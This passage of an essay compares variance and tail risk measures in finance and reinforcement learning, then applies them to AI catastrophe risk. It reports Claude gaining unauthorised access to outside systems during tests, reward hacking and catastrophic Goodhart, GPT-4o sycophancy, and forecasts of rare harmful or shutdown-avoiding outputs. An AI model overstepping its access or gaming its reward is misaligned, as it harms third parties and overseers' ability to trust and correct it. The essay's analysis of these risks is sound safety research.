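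He makes the same complaint about extreme value theory, because its results depend on a tail exponent that nobody can measure well. In his calculations, changing the exponent by less than the average estimation error can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. The effect is smaller in the example above, where lowering the exponent from 3 to 2 multiplies the 1-in-10,000 expected shortfall by about 2.5, though the factor grows for rarer events.

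Stress tests have a related problem because crises have no typical size under fat tails. In Taleb's data, falls of more than 10 times the average daily move had a mean size of 14.7 times that move, compared with 10.2 for a normal distribution. He cites the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted a credit crisis but not its extent, and was badly hurt. One remedy is a reverse stress test, which starts from the bank's failure and works backward to possible causes. This avoids guessing the size of the crisis, but someone must still judge whether those causes are plausible.

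Investors cannot change the distribution of market moves, but they can often cap their losses, as Taleb advises. The shape of the tail beyond the cap then no longer matters. For example, an investor who keeps 90% of a portfolio in Treasury bills and puts 10% into very risky assets can lose only about 10%, while another portfolio with the same variance might lose everything. Taleb also recommends borrowing less and keeping idle capital, which he compares to having a second kidney.

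This advice is sound when the floor on losses holds. A stop-loss order may fail when prices jump. Insurance depends on the insurer's ability to pay, as the banks that bought protection from AIG found. Taleb warns that an insurer can cap every claim and still face an enormous total. Cash kept out of the trade is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone else paying in a crisis.

Decisions about risk still require some number. A bank can't keep 90% of its assets in Treasury bills and go on lending as before, and a regulator has to say how much capital is enough. Someone who follows Taleb must also decide how low to set the floor and how much return to give up for it. These choices still depend on an estimate of the tail, and refusing to make one explicitly just makes it harder to see and criticise.

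That reply seems right to me only in part: some number is necessary, but it need not be a single best guess.

Suppose a fund wants to keep at least half its capital after a loss equal to the average over the worst 1 in 10,000 days. By the table above, it could hold assets worth 6.6 times its capital if the tail is exponential, 1.9 times if the tail exponent is 3, and 0.8 times if it is 2. Ten years of data are not enough to tell which case is correct, so a manager who wants to be safe in all three would hold at most 0.8 times the fund's capital, which rules out borrowing to invest.

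## 1982 to 2026: variance as a penalty in reinforcement learning

Banks mostly use risk measures to check positions that traders have already chosen. In reinforcement learning, designers can make a risk measure part of the goal, so the program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists variance, value at risk and expected shortfall as the most common risk measures in safety research.

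A reinforcement learning program, or agent, receives a numerical reward after each action it takes. One complete run, such as a game or a car journey, is called an episode, and its return is the total reward, though many systems count later rewards a little less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In training, the agent tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts its policy to raise the mean return. By this measure, a certain return of 1 is as good as a coin toss for 0 or 2.

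### Mean minus variance

A designer who wants steadier behaviour can train the agent to maximise

mean return − λ × variance of the return,

where λ is a positive number. At λ = 0.1, the agent will give up 0.1 of mean return to remove one unit of variance, so the coin toss scores 0.9 and the certain return scores 1.

Penalising variance in reinforcement learning applies Markowitz's trade-off to policies instead of portfolios. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out the connection and traces the approach to Matthew Sobel's 1982 work on the variance of rewards in sequential decisions. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Jain, Patil and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1989 paper by Filar, Kallenberg and Lee for the idea of subtracting variance as a penalty. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019)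 notes that a designer can also maximise the mean under a cap on variance, or minimise variance while requiring a certain mean.

Variance is less convenient in reinforcement learning than it was for Markowitz. An agent that maximises the mean can plan backwards, because its best action at any point doesn't depend on the rewards it has already collected. With a variance penalty, it can. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 10, and the agent can then collect a further reward of 1. If it always collects, its return is 1 or 11, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 25. If it collects only after a 0, its return is 1 or 10, with a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 20.25. When the score is the mean minus 0.2 times the variance, these policies score 1.00 and 1.45, so the agent does better by refusing the extra reward after a 10. But if it planned again after the toss, it would take the reward, since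 nothing uncertain remains.

Sobel found an equation for calculating the variance step by step, but according to *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), it lacks a property that a standard method of improving policies needs. Mannor and Tsitsiklis later proved that finding the best policy under a mean–variance goal is NP-hard even when the agent knows every probability, so no known method solves all large problems efficiently.

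Researchers kept using variance anyway. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) justifies this by noting that people already used variance-related criteria, including the Sharpe ratio, in practice.

### Policy A against a safe alternative

Suppose an agent must choose between policy A, which gains 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, and policy C, which always earns 0.9. A has a mean of 0.998999 and a variance of 1.002. C's variance is zero. An agent that knows these figures picks A when

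0.998999 − 1.002λ > 0.9,

which is true whenever λ is below about 0.099.

A cautious designer could choose a larger λ, but the agent would then reject harmless policies too. Policy B is noisy but safe, with a mean of 0.999 and a variance of 4, and the agent prefers C to B once λ exceeds about 0.025. When λ is between 0.025 and 0.099, the agent rejects B but accepts A, despite A's risk of ruin. No value of λ makes it accept B and reject A.

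In practice the agent has to estimate the variance. In 99% of cases, 10,000 episodes of A contain no ruin, so the sample variance is zero and A scores 1 to C's 0.9 at every λ. In the other 1%, A's observed mean falls to 0.8999 or lower, and the agent picks C even if λ is zero. The penalty therefore never changes the decision, which depends only on whether ruin occurred in training.

More training helps only slowly, and an agent that learns in the real world can't safely wait for ruin to occur. Ruin does no harm in a simulator, but it can occur there only if the simulator's builders thought to include it.

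The designer of an agent also often has to choose a number to represent a disaster, whereas the market determines an investor's losses. The table shows how the choice of number affects an agent that knows all the true probabilities.

| Reward for the disaster | A's mean | A's variance | The agent picks A over C if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99999 | 0.00012 | 826 |
| −100 | 0.9999 | 0.010 | 9.8 |
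| −1,000 | 0.9990 | 1.002 | 0.099 |
| −100,000 | 0.899999 | 10,000 | (never picks A) |

A designer who codes the explosion as −10 instead of −1,000 cuts A's variance by a factor of about 8,300. The agent would then reject A only at a λ above 826, and with a λ that high it would also reject a policy with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. If the designer uses −100,000, A's mean drops just below C's and the agent avoids A without any variance penalty. The reward assigned to the explosion therefore matters more here than λ, but neither affects the agent's choice if it estimates everything from episodes in which the explosion never occurs.

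### Tests with ordinary noise

Published tests of the variance penalty have mostly used a milder kind of risk. Jain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of four rooms and reach a goal with a reward of 50. Most squares gave no reward, but one patch gave random rewards from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8. An agent that maximised only the mean walked through the patch, because doing so didn't lower its average return. With a variance penalty, the agent took a different hallway, and its returns varied much less while their mean stayed about the same. The penalty also reduced variance in simulated walking and running tasks, but slightly lowered the mean return. In the four rooms, a very large λ discouraged the agent from exploring and made its performance worse.

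The patch is noisy on every visit, so the agent soon has plenty of evidence about it. A patch with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8,000 on each visit would have the same variance, 64, but the agent would probably never see that loss in training.

### Learning from the tail

Researchers who want to prevent rare disasters often use expected shortfall instead of variance, and train the agent to improve its average return in the worst episodes. This leaves very little data to learn from. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) tried to improve the estimate of expected shortfall with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from large losses to larger ones.

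In the first experiment, the agent had to minimise the average of the worst 0.2% of costs. It generated 2,000 costs in each round of training, so only four fell in that range. The costs followed power laws with tail exponents of 2.5, 1.7 and 1.25. Over 50 runs for each exponent, the agent approached the best policy faster by extrapolating than by averaging the four worst costs, and the advantage was larger for fatter tails. The test favoured extrapolation, because the costs came from the same family of curves that the method fits. At the two lower exponents the true variance is infinite, so a variance penalty could not have ranked the policies.

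Their second experiment concerned a firm that has sold an option and can buy other options to offset part of the risk. Those options are expensive, so the firm should not offset all of it. The researchers simulated a million price paths for each of several choices and found that the firm should offset about 60%. They then gave the agent only 1,000 or 10,000 paths per round and asked it to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. With 1,000 paths, that average is a single observation. Extrapolation again gave smaller errors, especially with 1,000 paths, but neither method settled on the correct answer.

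*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. The agent has sold an option that pays out only if an asset rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. It hedges by adjusting its holding of the asset every day. The simulated price makes a large jump about once in ten years on average. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two networks on the same paths to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. One used only the observed losses to estimate this average, and the other used extreme value theory.

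They tested both networks on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, where the option's payout was in the top 0.1%. Positive figures in the table are losses.

| | Ordinary paths, observed losses | Ordinary paths, extreme value theory | Extreme paths, observed losses | Extreme paths, extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
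| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two networks are nearly indistinguishable on ordinary paths, but extrapolation cuts the mean loss on extreme paths by 43%. The advantage held with both 50,000 and 400,000 training paths.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. They chose the extreme paths by the size of the option's payout, and these need not be the paths on which each network does worst. In a separate comparison, the two methods had about the same average over the worst 0.1% of losses. Extrapolation may therefore have moved some losses from the paths with the largest price rises to other paths. The method also never estimates a tail exponent of 2 or below, so it would probably understate the risk from very fat tails. Both networks trained on simulated prices that included the jumps, so the experiment did not test either network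 on a kind of disaster missing from its training data.

### How training on the worst episodes can stall

An agent that learns only from its worst episodes may also fail to learn from its successes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point for each step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the best mean return, but a long route around the guard has a better average over the worst 5% of episodes.

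In each round, the agent ran 400 episodes and learned from the worst 20. It sometimes took the long route in up to half of the episodes, but those were never among the worst 20, so it did not learn to prefer that route. In most rounds, the worst 20 episodes all returned −32 because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target, and it could not learn how to improve from identical returns.

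Running more episodes per round doesn't solve this. Greenberg and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance of escaping such a trap, and the limit falls as the number of episodes per round grows. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return and the agent learns from the worst 5% of 400 episodes in each round, the chance of escaping within a million rounds is below one in ten million.

Their remedy is to let the agent learn from all episodes at first and narrow gradually to the worst ones, while making dangerous conditions more common in training. The agent learned the long route only when both changes were combined. They also tested a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in 0.2% of decisions. The remedy reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. Ordinary training on the worst 1% did worse by that measure than training on the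 mean.

The remedy works only if the designer can control the dangerous conditions, such as how often the other car brakes. That assumption is reasonable for hazards the designer has thought of.

A variance penalty is less prone to this problem because the agent learns from every episode, including the successful ones. The guard in the maze is also present in about one in five episodes, so the returns of an agent that used the short route would soon vary.

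### A comparison on recorded data

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) compares several of these objectives in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. The agent guides a simulated robot through a maze and predicts a distribution of returns for each possible action. Kang and Kwon varied only the rule that turns this distribution into a score. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five training runs.

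| Scoring rule | Humanoid robot, large maze | Ant robot, maze with teleporters | Ant robot, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77 | 38 | 84 |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | 80 | 46 | 85 |
| Entropic risk (gives low returns exponentially more weight) | 79 | 44 | 86 |
| Expected shortfall | 83 | 54 | 2 |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 87 | 71 | 93 |

Expected shortfall beat the variance penalty in two of the mazes but failed almost completely in the third, even though the researchers had tuned it separately for each task. The cause may be similar to the one in Greenberg's maze. If many recorded attempts fail, the worst outcomes can look alike for every action. Kang and Kwon's own rule failed in a similar way when they made it more cautious by giving low returns much more weight. On one version of the third maze, its success rate fell from 94% at the default setting to zero.

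These figures measure task success, and the worst that can happen is that the robot doesn't reach its goal, so they can't show which rule best prevents a rare disaster. They suggest that a variance penalty is fairly harmless in such tasks, but not especially useful. The gains over the plain mean were between 1 and 8 percentage points, and the largest was about the size of the variation between training runs.

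At its default setting, the rule that Kang and Kwon call "variance-averse" approximates the expected value of the lowest of three random draws from the predicted returns. It doesn't calculate a variance. For policy A, the chance that at least one of three draws is ruin is about three in a million, so A scores 0.997. This rule, the most successful in the study, would therefore still rank A above C.

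### The case for variance in process control

Panda and colleagues defend variance on grounds other than preventing catastrophes. They argue that in manufacturing, consistent results can matter as much as good average ones. Engineers already think in terms of process variability, and λ lets them trade it against performance with a single parameter. The problem here is the overall spread of results, whereas expected shortfall concentrates on the tail.

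They tested this on the production of superconducting wire, whose quality depends on how much current it can carry without resistance. Using 970 minutes of factory data, they built a model that predicts this current from the heater settings and recent production. They then added normally distributed noise, which was stronger near the limits of the heater settings and after abrupt changes. The table summarises 400 test episodes for each λ.

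| λ | Mean current (amperes) | Standard deviation of current, late in the episode | Standard deviation of return | Average return in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

At a λ of 0.01, the standard deviation of the current fell by 74%, while its mean fell by only 6%. The average return in the worst tenth of episodes also rose. This makes sense when bad episodes are common and come from the same noise as the other episodes, because reducing that noise improves them too.

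The parameter λ is harder to interpret than this defence suggests. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the spread instead of reducing it. The researchers say that a λ of 1 worsened both the mean and the spread. But their figures show a higher mean current than at 0.01 or 0.1, and the best average in the worst tenth of episodes. They also note that the same λ means different things under different methods of estimating variance, so engineers must find a suitable value by trial and error.

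They proved that training settles down as long as the estimated variance stays below a cap, but the proof doesn't require the estimate to be accurate. Although the cap had no effect in their experiments once training had settled, a cap could hide much of the increase in variance caused by an enormous loss. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, which doesn't exclude policy A.

The case for penalizing variance is strong when the harmful variation is frequent enough to appear in training and no available policy can produce a loss many standard deviations below its mean return. The case is stronger if the policies' returns differ only in mean and scale, because variance ranks portfolios correctly under that condition. Ordinary heater noise in a wire factory probably comes close enough to meeting these conditions.

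If some heater settings carried a one-in-a-million chance of fire per episode, the 500 episodes in each training run would almost certainly not include a fire, so the agent could not learn from the variance penalty to avoid those settings. A fixed limit could prevent the agent from using them. Panda and colleagues already limited their agent to heater currents between 23.14 and 23.19 amperes.

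## What the financial failures show about avoiding AI catastrophes

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, have to succeed without ever having seen one. They can look for lessons in finance, which has the best-documented cases of experts trusting a risk measure that missed a disaster. Some of those lessons carry over well, but others depend on features of finance that AI doesn't share.

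### What carries over

A record without disasters can be as misleading in AI as in finance. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such cases. That scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

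Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. The choice of transcripts changes the estimate by a factor of about 2,500, much as the choice of years changed Long-Term Capital Management's (LTCM's) estimated volatility. All four break-ins came from tests built by one outside partner, so the danger depended mostly on whether the tests were set up correctly, which an average over all transcripts does not show. If an analyst scored each ordinary transcript as 1 and each break-in as −1,000, the variance over the 481 million would be about 0.008, the same as for a coin toss to gain or lose 0.09.

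Optimisation against the measure is also a problem in AI. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, so it can exploit flaws in the score without anyone intending it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes an agent trained on a racing video game that earned a high score without completing the course. Traders at UBS similarly found a gap in the bank's risk limits, apparently in good faith.

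Simultaneous losses may be a bigger problem for AI than they were for finance. LTCM's rivals took years to copy its trades, and copied them imperfectly. Companies that deploy the same AI model have exact copies from the first day, and an update changes all of them at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 one of the three, OpenAI, released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and withdrew it a week later after many users found it sycophantic.

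Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each year, and the chance that 50 fail together is far below one in a trillion. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies fail and a 99% chance that none do. Each company's variance is the same in both cases. The variance of the total number of failures is 1,000 times higher with the shared flaw, but calculating it requires knowing how the failures are related. A few decades of records would probably contain no failures from the shared flaw, and the variance estimated from them would then be zero.

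There are some protections. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but much less when the model keeps running and does something harmful that nobody notices.

### What finance had that AI lacks

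Market prices can be used to measure an investor's losses, but an AI catastrophe has no market price, so a variance penalty depends on whatever number the designer assigns to the catastrophe.

Banks hold capital to absorb losses. LTCM's owners could have survived August 1998 with a larger reserve, but no reserve can make up for an irreversible catastrophe. Measuring risk by variance lets smaller everyday fluctuations offset a higher chance of ruin, and that trade makes even less sense when nobody can recover.

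When LTCM and AIG ran out of reserves, fourteen firms rescued LTCM and the US government rescued AIG. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. Governments could cover larger losses, but no institution can insure against human extinction.

Finally, finance has long records, so Rahl could count large market moves over 29,000 trading days. But AI agents change so quickly that even a long record would mostly cover systems no longer in use. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of developing an agent, deploying it and learning from the results takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars.

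These four differences make variance a worse measure for AI than it was for finance. Other differences weaken the comparison. LTCM and AIG failed largely because trading partners demanded cash before the firms' bets could pay off, and an AI system faces nothing like these collateral calls. The financial cases therefore show how a risk measure can fail, but we can learn little from them about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and nothing about how likely one is. Society also survived every financial disaster on record, so none of them is an example of the outcome that people fear most from AI.

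AI developers can also test and correct a model in ways that investors can't test or correct a market. Nobody can rerun August 1998 with a different portfolio, but a developer can give a model the same input a thousand times, then change one word and try again. If the result is bad, the developer can retrain the model.

### Are AI harms fat-tailed?

Direct observations of AI harms are few and hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report an analysis in which an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Over a similar period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 the typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature,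 which the solar company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families were also suing AI companies over deaths.

This combination of fewer incidents per use and larger maximum losses is the pattern that someone who judges risk by variance would be most likely to misread. But it doesn't show how heavy the tail is, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if nothing else changes. If incidents double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, and the year's largest loss is then typically twice as large with a tail exponent of 3 and eight times as large with an exponent of 1. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger, but those examples are illustrations chosen from news reports and court cases. Trout and colleagues say their data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong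 conclusions. They claim only that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control the extremes. Many of them work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risk, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

One possible reason to expect fat tails is theoretical. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) considers a system that stays safe while some quantity, perhaps the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, is below a threshold. The quantity fluctuates at random and sometimes rises above the threshold, at which point the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss.

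Whether this produces a fat tail depends on how the loss varies beyond the threshold. Suppose the loss at a distance d past the threshold is 1/√d. The loss then exceeds y only if the quantity lands less than 1/y² past the threshold. If the quantity is about equally likely to land anywhere in that region, the chance of such a loss is proportional to y^(−2), which is a power law with an exponent of 2, and the variance is infinite. But this assumes that crossing the threshold by a wide margin does less harm than barely crossing it, which is hard to reconcile with most ideas of AI risk.

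In the standard example that Perrier works from, the size of the jump instead grows with the square root of d. If the loss is proportional to the jump, doubling the loss requires the quantity to go four times as far past the threshold. When the quantity is normally distributed, the loss has a thinner tail than a normal distribution. It has a fat tail only if the quantity does. The paper combines features of both versions and uses no data, so its conclusion about fat tails comes from its assumptions. Its suggestion to find such quantities, monitor them and keep them well below the threshold is more useful.

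The largest recent source of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025, showing them the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Each specialist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society.

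The specialists' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk if organisations carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues say these figures summarize what the specialists believed and are not calibrated frequencies. The specialists disagreed most about the extremes, rated only risks in their own areas and may have been more worried than their peers. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which required at least 800 million deaths. The study's definition includes some recoverable events, since its financial threshold is well below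 the $182.3 billion of public aid made available to AIG.

The 18 figures also can't be added up. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same underlying event caused all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%. The specialists did not estimate the combined probability. It depends on how correlated the risks are, as it did for UBS's tranches of mortgage securities.

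The case that AI harms are fat-tailed is therefore plausible but weak. The argument against variance doesn't require fat tails, only the possibility that an AI system will cause one rare loss far larger than its everyday errors. Policy A, with its one-in-a-million loss of 1,000, has no fat tail in the strict sense, but judged by variance, it still looks safer than a harmless alternative.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

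A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send it billions. If none of the tests produces a harmful answer, their sample variance is zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from such tests. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer in the test still has some probability of producing a harmful one, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. A developer can calculate this probability directly from the model for a particular harmful answer, or estimate it for a broader class of answers by sampling many responses.

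The highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. If one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −log₁₀ p falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose one test query in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in n cuts −log₁₀ p from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, −log₁₀ p falls to 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19 over the next three tenfold increases, so the most dangerous query in a million would produce the harmful answer about 6.5% of the time.

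The researchers transformed the ten highest scores to make their pattern straight, then fitted a line to them. They compared this with a forecast that used the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and assumed a normal distribution. This comparison is a good test of the second-moment approach. Most of the tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, and one set concerned choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

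| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in a large deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Even the better method is rough, since an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But its mistakes were safer, because it underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the forecast based on the mean and standard deviation. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

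The method was checked on simulated deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, but real deployments can be millions of times as large. The test queries also came from the same source as the deployment queries, whereas real attackers adapt. Finally, someone has to name the harmful behaviour first, so the method can't find a danger that nobody has thought of.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, that forecasts of this kind can fail badly on real queries. They used toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. The main danger is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of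 containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. No method of extrapolating from the other prompts can reliably make up for the missing attacks.

They therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, measured how far the forecast was from the worst results, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model simply to be safer. In a maze with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did. Both methods also reduced the worst risks.

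This approach can make a model more predictable by making it consistently bad. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this and always split the prompts the same way, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, they blocked training signals that would directly make any prompt riskier. They also checked that models had not learned to leak the password later in a reply, where the training measure would miss it. In 8,064 sampled replies, the original model leaked it 388 times and the trained model never did.

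The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the tests were artificial. Training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it is useful against known kinds of attack but can't make up for the lack of data on an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers of language models often try to limit unexpected behaviour with a penalty other than variance. They start from a trusted model, train it to earn a high reward, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the trusted model's behaviour. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each action's probability under the new model by its probability under the trusted one, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's actions.

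Like variance, KL divergence can understate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a new policy copies the trusted one, except that it takes a disastrous action one time in a million instead of one time in a trillion. The disaster is now a million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000013.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the problem can be much worse when the reward is flawed. They treat the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are more likely than under any exponential distribution, then some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping their KL divergence from the trusted model arbitrarily close to zero and being no more useful than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

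A policy that earns a reward above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the trusted policy, adds at least 10 to its average reward. If rewards under the trusted policy have a tail exponent of 3, with a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 1,000, the KL divergence is about 0.15. A policy that instead earns more than a million one time in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. The rarer and more extreme the error a policy exploits, the smaller the penalty. If the chance of exceeding a reward t is e^(−t), a thin exponential tail, the KL divergence is about 10 in both cases, so the penalty works.

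The parallel between KL divergence and variance is close but not exact. The policy that earns a million one time in 100,000 has a variance of at least 10 million, so a variance penalty would rule it out. Variance does better than KL divergence in this case because the rare event produces an enormous reward. But if the rare event is a disaster that the reward doesn't record, it doesn't affect the variance of the reward. A variance penalty would also miss a policy that exploits the same small error on every answer, because its reward hardly varies.

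The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also tested two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with thin tails. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, the best example was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the larger model had only 7 billion parameters, and the tests measured the rewards, not the errors in them. The positive result for thin tails also assumes that errors are independent of true value, an assumption the researchers doubt.

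Schwarzer and Niekum later proved a related result about forecasting. No matter how small the KL divergence is between the queries used in testing and those in deployment, the worst risks in a large enough deployment can differ by any amount. The cause is the same, even though their result doesn't involve a flawed reward, since KL divergence gives little weight to very rare events.

A developer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, which limits how much a policy can gain from one extreme error. The cap doesn't limit real-world harm, and policy A's rewards are already bounded.

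### A low estimate that may not last

AI companies have begun to publish estimates of catastrophic risk that don't use variance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably stop most harm from any misaligned ones. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which a variance cannot do. It also acknowledges that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

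METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

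How long a risk estimate stays low depends on why it is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to attempt it and to get past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1%, 10% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. Chances of 100%, 1% and 5% give the same result. But if the next model is certainly capable, the risk in the first case rises to 5%, while in the second it stays at 0.05%. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so an estimate that is low because of limited capability may soon be out of date.

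LTCM's estimate of volatility also depended on conditions that changed. An AI developer can at least get some warning of such a change by testing each new model's capabilities before using it.

Those tests need a clear threshold for action. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if it is reached well before the danger. But a developer that can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold has lost some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

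### Choosing a criterion

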